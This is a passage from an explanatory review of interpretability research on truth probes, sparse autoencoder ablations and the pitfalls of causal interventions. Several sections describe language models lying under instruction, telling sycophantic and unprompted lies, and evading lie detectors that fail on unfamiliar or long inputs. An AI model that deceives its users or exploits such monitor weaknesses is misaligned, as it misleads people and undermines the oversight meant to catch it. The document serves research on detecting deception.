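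The last row is harder to reconcile with a truth direction, because a direction found from text without any facts in it had a large effect on the answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the Spanish statements, the only ones on which they tested interventions. Repeating the test on the negated translations would help separate the two, because a truth direction should still push answers towards TRUE there, while a direction for likely text should not. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) extended such interventions to sets of several directions, which could also flip answers to factual statements.

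### Why "not" reverses a truth probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their model of an activation vector is

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $t_G$ a general truth direction and $t_P$ a direction whose meaning depends on polarity. True and false affirmative statements differ along $t_G+t_P$, and negated ones along $t_G-t_P$. If a probe fitted to affirmative statements points along $t_G+t_P$, it separates negated statements in proportion to

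$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\|t_G\|^2-\|t_P\|^2.$$

When the two directions have equal length, the probe can't separate negated statements at all. When $t_P$ is longer, it gets them backwards.

Bürger and colleagues' method, TTPD, fits both directions to a mixture of affirmative and negated statements and classifies by $t_G$ alone. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, TTPD correctly classified 94% of simple statements and 95% of statements from 52 more realistic scenarios in which a model lies, where logistic regression scored 79%. (The abstract on the conference website gives 82% for the scenarios.) A reader asked whether $t_G$ is an elementary feature that the model uses or a combination of others. Bürger replied that a combination was possible and pointed to how well $t_G$ generalises. Good generalisation is evidence about how well truth can be decoded with $t_G$, but not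 about whether the model uses $t_G$.

The two directions also change in strength from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. With $t_P$ this much stronger, the formula predicts that a probe fitted to affirmative statements will score false negated statements above true ones, and probes fitted to affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 did have an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, the two directions were about equally strong, and in later layers $t_G$ dominated. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe, though it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful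 transfer.

Other changes also made the probes work less well. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, probes fitted to the new text had directions almost perpendicular to those of the original probes. A probe fitted to statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities, although a probe fitted to the five-city statements reached 0.82.

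### One truth direction or many

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concluded from such failures that a model has no universal truth direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, object that a general direction may exist even if probes fitted to a single task miss it. They also question the use of ordinary angles to compare probes, because most directions in a layer hardly vary. They weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

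$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

Suppose that two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) on uncorrelated directions with variances of 1 and 0.0001. Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.98, which makes them look nearly opposite, but weighting each direction by its variance gives +0.98.

The weighted similarity predicted how well a probe would transfer between datasets with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary similarity. The close fit is partly expected, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data, and a probe whose readings closely match those of an accurate probe will also be accurate.

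In Llama-3.3-70B, probes fitted to any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They mostly failed on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe fitted to all the datasets worked on all of them, so a general truth direction exists.

Ying and colleagues then steered a smaller model along the directions they had found. Most of the domain-specific directions made correct answers to factual questions more likely relative to wrong ones, by about 5% on average, while the general direction made them about 7% less likely. The model may not use the general direction to answer such questions, but the effects are too small to settle this.

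### Sparse autoencoders

A probe's direction may combine many features, only some of which affect the model's answers, but these experiments treat it as a single thing. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated a truth probe into its features to find out which ones affect the answers.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each activation vector with a few items from a long list of learned features. Its encoder computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature, and most of these are zero for any given input. Its decoder adds up the features' fixed directions $d_i$ in those proportions:

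$$h \approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. Training makes the reconstruction accurate while keeping the number of active features small. Researchers use these features because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Nothing in the training requires the language model to use the features, however, and Tiwari and colleagues cite evaluations in which they gave weaker control over behaviour than features learned from labelled examples.

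If $w$ is the probe's direction, its reading $w\cdot h$ is approximately a constant plus the sum of $f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$ over features, where $f_i$ is a feature's strength and $w\cdot d_i$ is its alignment with the probe. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 contributes 1.5.

### Ranking and ablating the features

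The task came from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). A prompt tells Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that it is dishonest and must assess a statement incorrectly, answering only "True" or "False". Tiwari and colleagues used 1,600 statements, both affirmative and negated. Their probe was the $t_G$ of Bürger and colleagues, fitted at layer 20. Under the deceptive prompt it still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, and the experiment went as follows:

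1. Rank the features by alignment with the probe, $|w\cdot d_i|$.
2. Rank them again by how sensitive the output is to them. With $M$ for the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", the measure is the average of $|\partial M/\partial f_i|$ over the statements.
3. Form three sets of equal size: features near the top of both rankings (shared), features near the top of the alignment ranking only (probe-only) and random features.
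4. Ablate a set by subtracting its features' contributions $f_i d_i$ from the activations. Let the rest of the model run, then count the changed answers and measure how far the probe's reading moves.

The two rankings had little in common. Their top 16 shared two features, and their top 200 shared 22. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features, which is far above chance.

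Ablating 16 shared features changed 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating probe-only features changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it. However, ablating probe-only features shifted the probe's output more than ablating shared features did, with relative shifts of 0.24 and 0.05.

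The order was the same in five repeats with different random seeds. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with shared features changing 12.2% of the answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The effect of shared features peaked at 31% with 96 features and fell to 10% with 126, because the lower-ranked ones pushed the answers the other way.

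Tiwari and colleagues also selected features with a mask trained to pick a small set whose contributions add up to the probe's reading, so the selection takes account of how active the features are. The table compares sets of 16 features.

| Features chosen by | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the reading (mask) | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Both rankings (shared) | 12.1% | 0.049 |
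| Alignment alone | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Output sensitivity alone | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Chance | 0.8% | 0.002 |

### What the ablations say about the probe

The probe's direction affects the answers. Removing it completely changed 18.1% of them, barely more than removing the 16 features chosen by the mask did. Those features also changed the probe's reading the most. Since the parts of the activations that produce most of the reading also influence the model's answers, the study is weak evidence for a general gap between what a truth probe reads and what drives the answer. It is much better evidence against judging a feature's importance from the probe's weights, and Tiwari and colleagues limit their conclusion in the same way.

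They say the best-aligned features did poorly because alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. This can't be the whole explanation, because those features were quite active. Ablating them removed 13.9% of the activation vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared set. Perhaps many of them are about equally active for every statement, in which case they would shift the probe's reading without helping to tell true statements from false ones.

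The ablations also didn't make the model more truthful. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but "True" answers were also more likely to change (12%, compared with 4% of "False" answers). Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so about 74 of the 90 changed answers had been correct.

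The shared features may therefore favour the word "True" as an answer rather than represent that a statement is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends varying which symbol stands for which answer. For example, if "A" meant "true" in half of the prompts and "B" meant "true" in the other half, a feature that represents truth should push the model towards whichever letter means "true" in that prompt.

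The ablation may leave some information about truth in place, because it subtracts only what the autoencoder has captured. The autoencoder's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real activations and a normalised squared error of 0.21. The problem was much worse for a second probe, which detects code written to pass visible tests without solving the task. Reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's reading. Ablating features changed about a third of the predictions the probe made from reconstructed activations, but almost none of those it made from the real ones. Tiwari and colleagues drew no causal conclusion from that case.

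The paper also left out a logistic-regression probe because its top features depended on the regularization. With the strongest penalty tested, only about 4 of the probe's top 30 features matched those found without a penalty, although training accuracy never fell below 98%. The main results come from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task, so the percentages may not carry over to other probes.

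### A detector needs different evidence from an explanation

A truth probe used to detect false or deceptive outputs has to work on kinds of input that were not in its training data, without relying on cues that merely accompanied deception there. It also has to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the outputs it rates as 90% likely to be deceptive are deceptive. Like the alarm for sleeper agents, it doesn't have to read a feature that the model uses, so the general direction found by Ying and colleagues could be a good detector even if it plays no part in producing answers.

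Calibration matters because deception may be rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of deceptive outputs and 5% of honest ones. On a test where half of the outputs are deceptive, 95% of the detector's flags are correct. If only 1% of outputs in normal use are deceptive, about 16% of its flags are correct.

Explaining why the model gave an answer requires evidence from interventions, not just an accurate probe. A direction that detects truth poorly may still steer the model well, like the one Marks and Tegmark found using likely and unlikely text.

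The two uses may be related. A feature that the model's answers depend on might make a more robust detector, because the model couldn't easily lose it without also changing its behaviour. This is an empirical question, and testing the detector under new conditions is the most direct way to measure its robustness.

### Deception detectors under new conditions

A lie detector can score well overall yet miss nearly all of the lies that matter most, those a model tells without being instructed to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Most of the deceptive responses followed an added instruction to deceive. Without that instruction, the detectors flagged only 9% of the smaller model's lies and 2% of the larger one's. Missing these lies barely affected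 the overall score because they made up only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive responses and 122 of the larger one's 2,928.

The detectors may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this confound with a control in which the inserted responses state no value, so whether the model is lying never varies. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

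A probe fitted only to honest answers has a similar problem. The truth of a statement and the model's answer always agree in the probe's training data, so the probe may have learned either one. If it learned the answer, its predictions will reverse when the model lies. An AUROC of 0.1 for truth is an AUROC of 0.9 for the opposite label, so a score far below chance doesn't show that the model has lost the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore recommends fitting truth probes to both honest and deceptive contexts.

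*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found a drop of this size. A probe based on the work of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues scored 0.899 on models' own responses but 0.105 on a test of compliance. The paper proposes a new probe whose training data include questions where the instructions conflict with the correct answer.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, found that published deception probes also often flagged responses that were false but not deceptive. In some of these responses, the model was being sarcastic or playing a medieval peasant, and in others it recited or translated a deceptive line on request.

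Training a probe on more kinds of data helps, as the joint probe of Ying and colleagues shows, but only for the kinds of deception included in that data. Training the language model further can also make a probe worse. Probes fitted to ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt (text that sets the model's role before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the training data or the layer did. Choosing the best single probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032. Matching probes to types of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108, but someone who doesn't know which type to expect can't count on that gain.

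Even without deception, a truth probe can fail on text from a different source. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the linguistic register harmed probes little, negation harmed them more, and moving them from one collection of exam questions to another could make them fail.

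Long inputs are another problem for detectors in real use. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth probes transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to longer ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that activation probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

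## Interventions that mislead: effects through a direction the network does not use

Interventions exposed many of the misleading probes in the earlier cases, but they can mislead too. An edit may change the output as predicted while acting through a part of the network that normally has no influence on it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this effect in a network with three hidden units and then looked for it in language models.

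### A complete effect through idle units

The network takes a number $x$ and returns it. Its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit copies the input but does not affect the output. The second would strongly affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input, so only the third unit carries $x$ to the output.

Take one run with $x=1$ and another with $x=5$, and patch from the second run into the first along the equal mix of units one and two, $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden states differ by $(4,0,4)$, and this difference has a component of $4/\sqrt2$ along $v$. The patched state is therefore

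$$(1,0,1)+\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2}=(3,2,1),$$

and the output is $2\times2+1=5$. Patching the third unit would have had the same effect, yet here that unit still holds 1.

Of units one and two, only the first differs between the two runs and only the second can change the output. A patch along $v$ moves both, so the difference in the first changes the second. Someone who saw only the output would rightly conclude that the network uses $x$, but would look for it in the wrong units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. Here a larger patch reveals the mistake, because replacing units one and two completely gives $(5,0,1)$ and leaves the output at 1.

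### Names in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then studied sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the language model GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. A few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads, called name movers, use this signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, so it can bypass the MLP in layer 8, the small network that processes each token separately. Wang and colleagues had not found that this MLP contributed significantly.

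Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in the MLP's activations that seemed to carry the signal. The MLP has 3,072 units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues split the direction into a part that can affect the output and a disconnected part that can't. They patched between sentences with the two names in opposite order and measured how far the model's log-odds preference for the correct name fell. A fall of 100% removes the preference, and a larger fall reverses it.

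| What they replaced | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like the mixed direction in the small network. It loses most of its effect without a part that has no effect of its own, and replacing the whole layer achieves nothing. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. (There, "disconnected" means that three name mover heads don't read it, which is only an approximation, since other components might.)

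Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had new names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction in the trained MLP can't show that it has learned anything about them.

The same thing happened with facts in the larger GPT2-XL. Patches along a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they stopped working when their disconnected part was removed. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a popular method of editing facts, which changes one layer's weights, is nearly equivalent to such an intervention in layers 20 to 35. This would explain why others had managed to edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

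### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about a network's geometry that a good method should find.

Their main objection is that removing the disconnected part also makes the test reject the third unit of the small network, which plainly carries $x$. Lowering the second unit by 1 and raising the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third unit's direction counts as disconnected. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation for the mixed direction gives 2.6, so the test ranks the wrong direction above the right one.

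This depends on the length of the vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and after rescaling to that length, both directions give the full 5. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would enlarge the shortfall, but rescaling removes the shortfall.) With or without rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone. In GPT-2, however, it did distinguish the MLP from the residual stream.

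Wu and colleagues also point out that the small network has two valid descriptions. In coordinates rotated by 45°, the first two units contribute $x$ and $-x$ to the output, so the network computes $x-x+x$. Patching along $v$ changes only the first term and gives $5-1+1=5$. Makelov and colleagues accept this description of the small network but consider a similar one unlikely for GPT-2, where nearly every MLP between two communicating heads would have to contain signals that cancel.

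The third objection is that the effect was too small. The patch flipped 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything, since distributed alignment search has reached around 85% elsewhere. They also warn that the preference measure can fall by half when a probability drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% fall in the log odds leaves odds of about 6 to 1. The patch therefore had a substantial effect, although it rarely changed the answer. The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger, because each direction there came from a single pair of facts and might not work for any other.

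The two groups agree on most of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the best direction in the residual stream produced the predicted name in 70% of cases, and the best direction in the MLP did so in 4%. The MLP direction's effect shows how editing the layer can change the output, whatever one calls the direction. Anyone who claims that the layer normally carries the signal also has to explain why replacing the whole layer makes no difference.

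### Activations the network never produces

The patched state $(3,2,1)$ can't occur in normal processing, because the second unit is always 0. Grant, Han and colleagues argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that interventions often create such states. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which lies $1.41r$ from the centre. Mixing coordinates this way can produce points outside any shape except a box lined up with the axes. In tests of three common methods, including distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders, the edited activations differed more from the natural ones than natural samples differed from one another.

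An intervention can create an unnatural state and still support a correct conclusion. Patching the third unit of the small network, which is the right one to patch, gives $(1,0,5)$. This state never occurs naturally either, but the mismatched value is in a unit with no outgoing connections. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless, at least for claims about the output.

The harmful cases activate a pathway that is normally silent. In one of their examples, a network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive:

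$$\begin{aligned}u_1&=\text{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),\\u_2&=\text{ReLU}(h_2-0.5),\\u_3&=\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).\end{aligned}$$

Inputs in class A produce the hidden states $(1,0,1,0)$, which activates $u_1$, and $(0,1,1,0)$, which activates $u_2$. Inputs in class B produce $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, which activate neither unit. A third unit, $u_3$, is inactive for all four states. Adding the difference between the class averages, $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$, to the first B state makes the network assign the input to class A, as someone looking for a "class A direction" would predict, but only because the addition switches on $u_3$.

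Grant and colleagues then move the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The network no longer classifies the input as A, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from the unnatural pathway. But this mixture, $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, is the midpoint of the two A states, and the network doesn't classify that midpoint as A. An average of natural activations may itself be unnatural, so this correction can also remove real effects.

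They had more success with a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural without reducing the interventions' accuracy. On artificial data, directions found with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of the search. They caution that staying closer to natural activations lowers the risk of activating a silent pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

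### When the rest of the network compensates

An intervention can also have too small an effect, because later parts of the network respond to it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this by replacing one attention head's output with its output on unrelated text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the score of the correct next token, leaving aside anything it does through later components. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5 and the replacement removes it, but the score falls by only 0.2. The rest of the network has then made up for 0.3:

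$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}=-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3.$$

In several model families, self-repair occurred on ordinary text for many heads in the later layers. It was usually partial and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with a large direct effect, the size of that effect barely predicted the damage from ablating them.

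Some of this compensation is just arithmetic. Before computing its scores, a language model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If the original score was 15 and the amplification is 2%, the change in the score is

$$0.02\times15-1.02\times0.5=-0.21,$$

which is less than half of the expected drop of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair.

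Ablating a head can change what other components contribute. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when the three main name mover heads in GPT-2 Small were ablated, two heads that normally counteract them accounted for 39% of the compensation. When ablating a head has little effect, measuring how the later components change can show whether they compensated.

### A mapping flexible enough to fit any algorithm

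A variable that the network encodes nonlinearly would require a more flexible mapping than the rotations in distributed alignment search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the mapping, every network can be aligned with every algorithm for the same task. They made five assumptions:

1. There are countably many possible inputs, as with text or digital images.
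2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions make the mapping powerful. If every input produces a different activation vector, the mapping can in effect identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, it can return an activation vector that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires. The interventions then succeed perfectly, even though the mapping implements the algorithm and the network does not.

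Flexible mappings can also achieve this in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained them on the task with two names, using language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The swaps worked perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't do the task and so don't meet the fifth assumption. In small networks that compared pairs of objects, linear mappings worked well in early layers and poorly in the third. This difference seemed to show where the network held its intermediate results, but it disappeared with flexible mappings, which worked almost perfectly in every layer.

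Restricting the mapping to rotations or other linear maps means it can fail, so success becomes informative. In the model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of a linear mapping rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect from the start. However, a linear mapping can miss features that the network encodes nonlinearly, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. A better test set also helps. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

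A linear restriction still doesn't guarantee that the network implements the proposed algorithm. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model in which one unit records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on the rest of the network. Suppose that this unit is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and that a second coordinate, which decides the verb, is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man" then gives $(-2,-1)$, and "the woman" gives $(2,-1)$. Patching from the second into the first along the direction that weights both coordinates equally gives $(0,1)$, so "is" becomes "are" and gender appears to control the number of the verb.

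In this case the model's ordinary behaviour reveals the error, because the model writes "the woman is". Checking for unnatural values might not reveal it. The second coordinate varies normally, unlike the idle unit in the example from Makelov and colleagues, and the patch sets that coordinate to the value it has for any plural subject. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search found such features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, when it used linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

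### Causal relevance and causal role

Even an effect through the normal pathway may not reveal what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, the operation it performs.

Suppose a unit always has the value 1, and the next layer uses this constant to compute an object count. Setting the unit to zero would make the count wrong, so the unit is causally relevant. But it doesn't encode the count, and patching in its value from any other image would change nothing. Ablation alone can't distinguish this unit from one that encodes the count.

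Neuroscientists have found the same problem in songbirds. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, which suggests that the region produces some part of the song. But after permanent damage to this region, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the effect of sudden silencing on downstream circuits that depend on the region's input. The immediate disruption therefore reflects both the silenced region and the response of the rest of the brain, as with an ablated attention head.

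Their example from the motor cortex concerns how several components depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already chosen, the activity of neurons on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity by itself, the two might hold redundant copies, or they might depend on each other. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, its activity returned to the right pattern soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the waiting period.

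Together, the two experiments support the view that the two sides are partly redundant modules, each able to maintain the plan and to restore it in the other. The first experiment alone might suggest that the silenced side doesn't matter, since the activity survives without it. The second shows that the recovery relied on the other side.

Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a role by first stating the operation, then deriving where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. Two accounts that both predict a drop in performance usually differ on these details.

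### Averages and single cases

Most intervention experiments measure an average effect over a set of inputs, but researchers often use them to make claims about single cases. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, ablating a component makes a language model refuse 20 it used to answer and answer 20 it used to refuse. The refusal rate stays the same, even though the ablation changed 40 of the outcomes.

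Joshi and colleagues therefore separate evidence about interventions from counterfactual evidence, which concerns what would have happened on the same input if something inside the model had been different. For instance, when a particular prompt has got past a model's safeguards, one can ask which change in the activations would have caused a refusal. They argue that many common interpretations need counterfactual evidence. Researchers may call a group of components the key mediator of a behaviour when their experiment shows only that ablating the group changes behaviour on the tested prompts. Similarly, someone who names a sparse autoencoder feature after a concept usually has evidence only about when the feature is active.

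In an artificial network, a researcher can see the counterfactual output of an edit by running the same prompt with and without it. It is harder to tell whether the edit changed only the intended concept, especially when two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, always change together in the available examples. Joshi and colleagues conclude that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, meaning data in which someone has varied the concepts in known ways. Even with such data, a result for one prompt may not hold for others.

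### What makes an intervention persuasive

A persuasive intervention begins with a prediction of the direction and size of the change. Suppose a vision model can answer with any number from one to ten, and a researcher claims that a certain direction represents the count. "Patching will change the answer" is a weak prediction, because damage that made the model pick at random among the other nine answers would always make it true. A stronger prediction is that patching from an image with seven objects into one with four will change the answer to seven. The same damage would make that prediction true only 11% of the time. Stating the prediction first also keeps the researcher from looking at the results and then choosing whichever layer or measure fits the claim.

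The new values should come from real inputs where possible. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied a feature by up to 15, which makes an unnatural state much more likely. They recommend reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts, since an edit that looks harmless in one context may change the output in another.

A random control must change the activations by as much as the intervention does, along directions in which they normally vary as much as they do along the chosen ones. If a direction was found by searching for effects, a random direction is too weak a control because it wasn't selected for its effect. A fair control is to run the same search where it should find nothing, such as in a network with random weights. Neither the MLP direction in GPT-2 nor the flexible mappings did better than this control.

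A direction's proposed role also implies that some things should stay the same under patching. If the direction encodes only whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, patching between two singular subjects should not change the verb, and patching from singular to plural should not change which person the model identifies as the one the sentence is about. Replacing the whole component is another check, but a null result needs a positive control, and the component might contain two signals that actually cancel each other out.

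The final test should use inputs that differ in whatever the method could have memorised. For the task with two names, that means new names and new sentence patterns. New names were enough to expose the flexible mappings but not the MLP direction, which kept its effect on new names and sentence patterns because the idle dimensions it relies on are present for every sentence.
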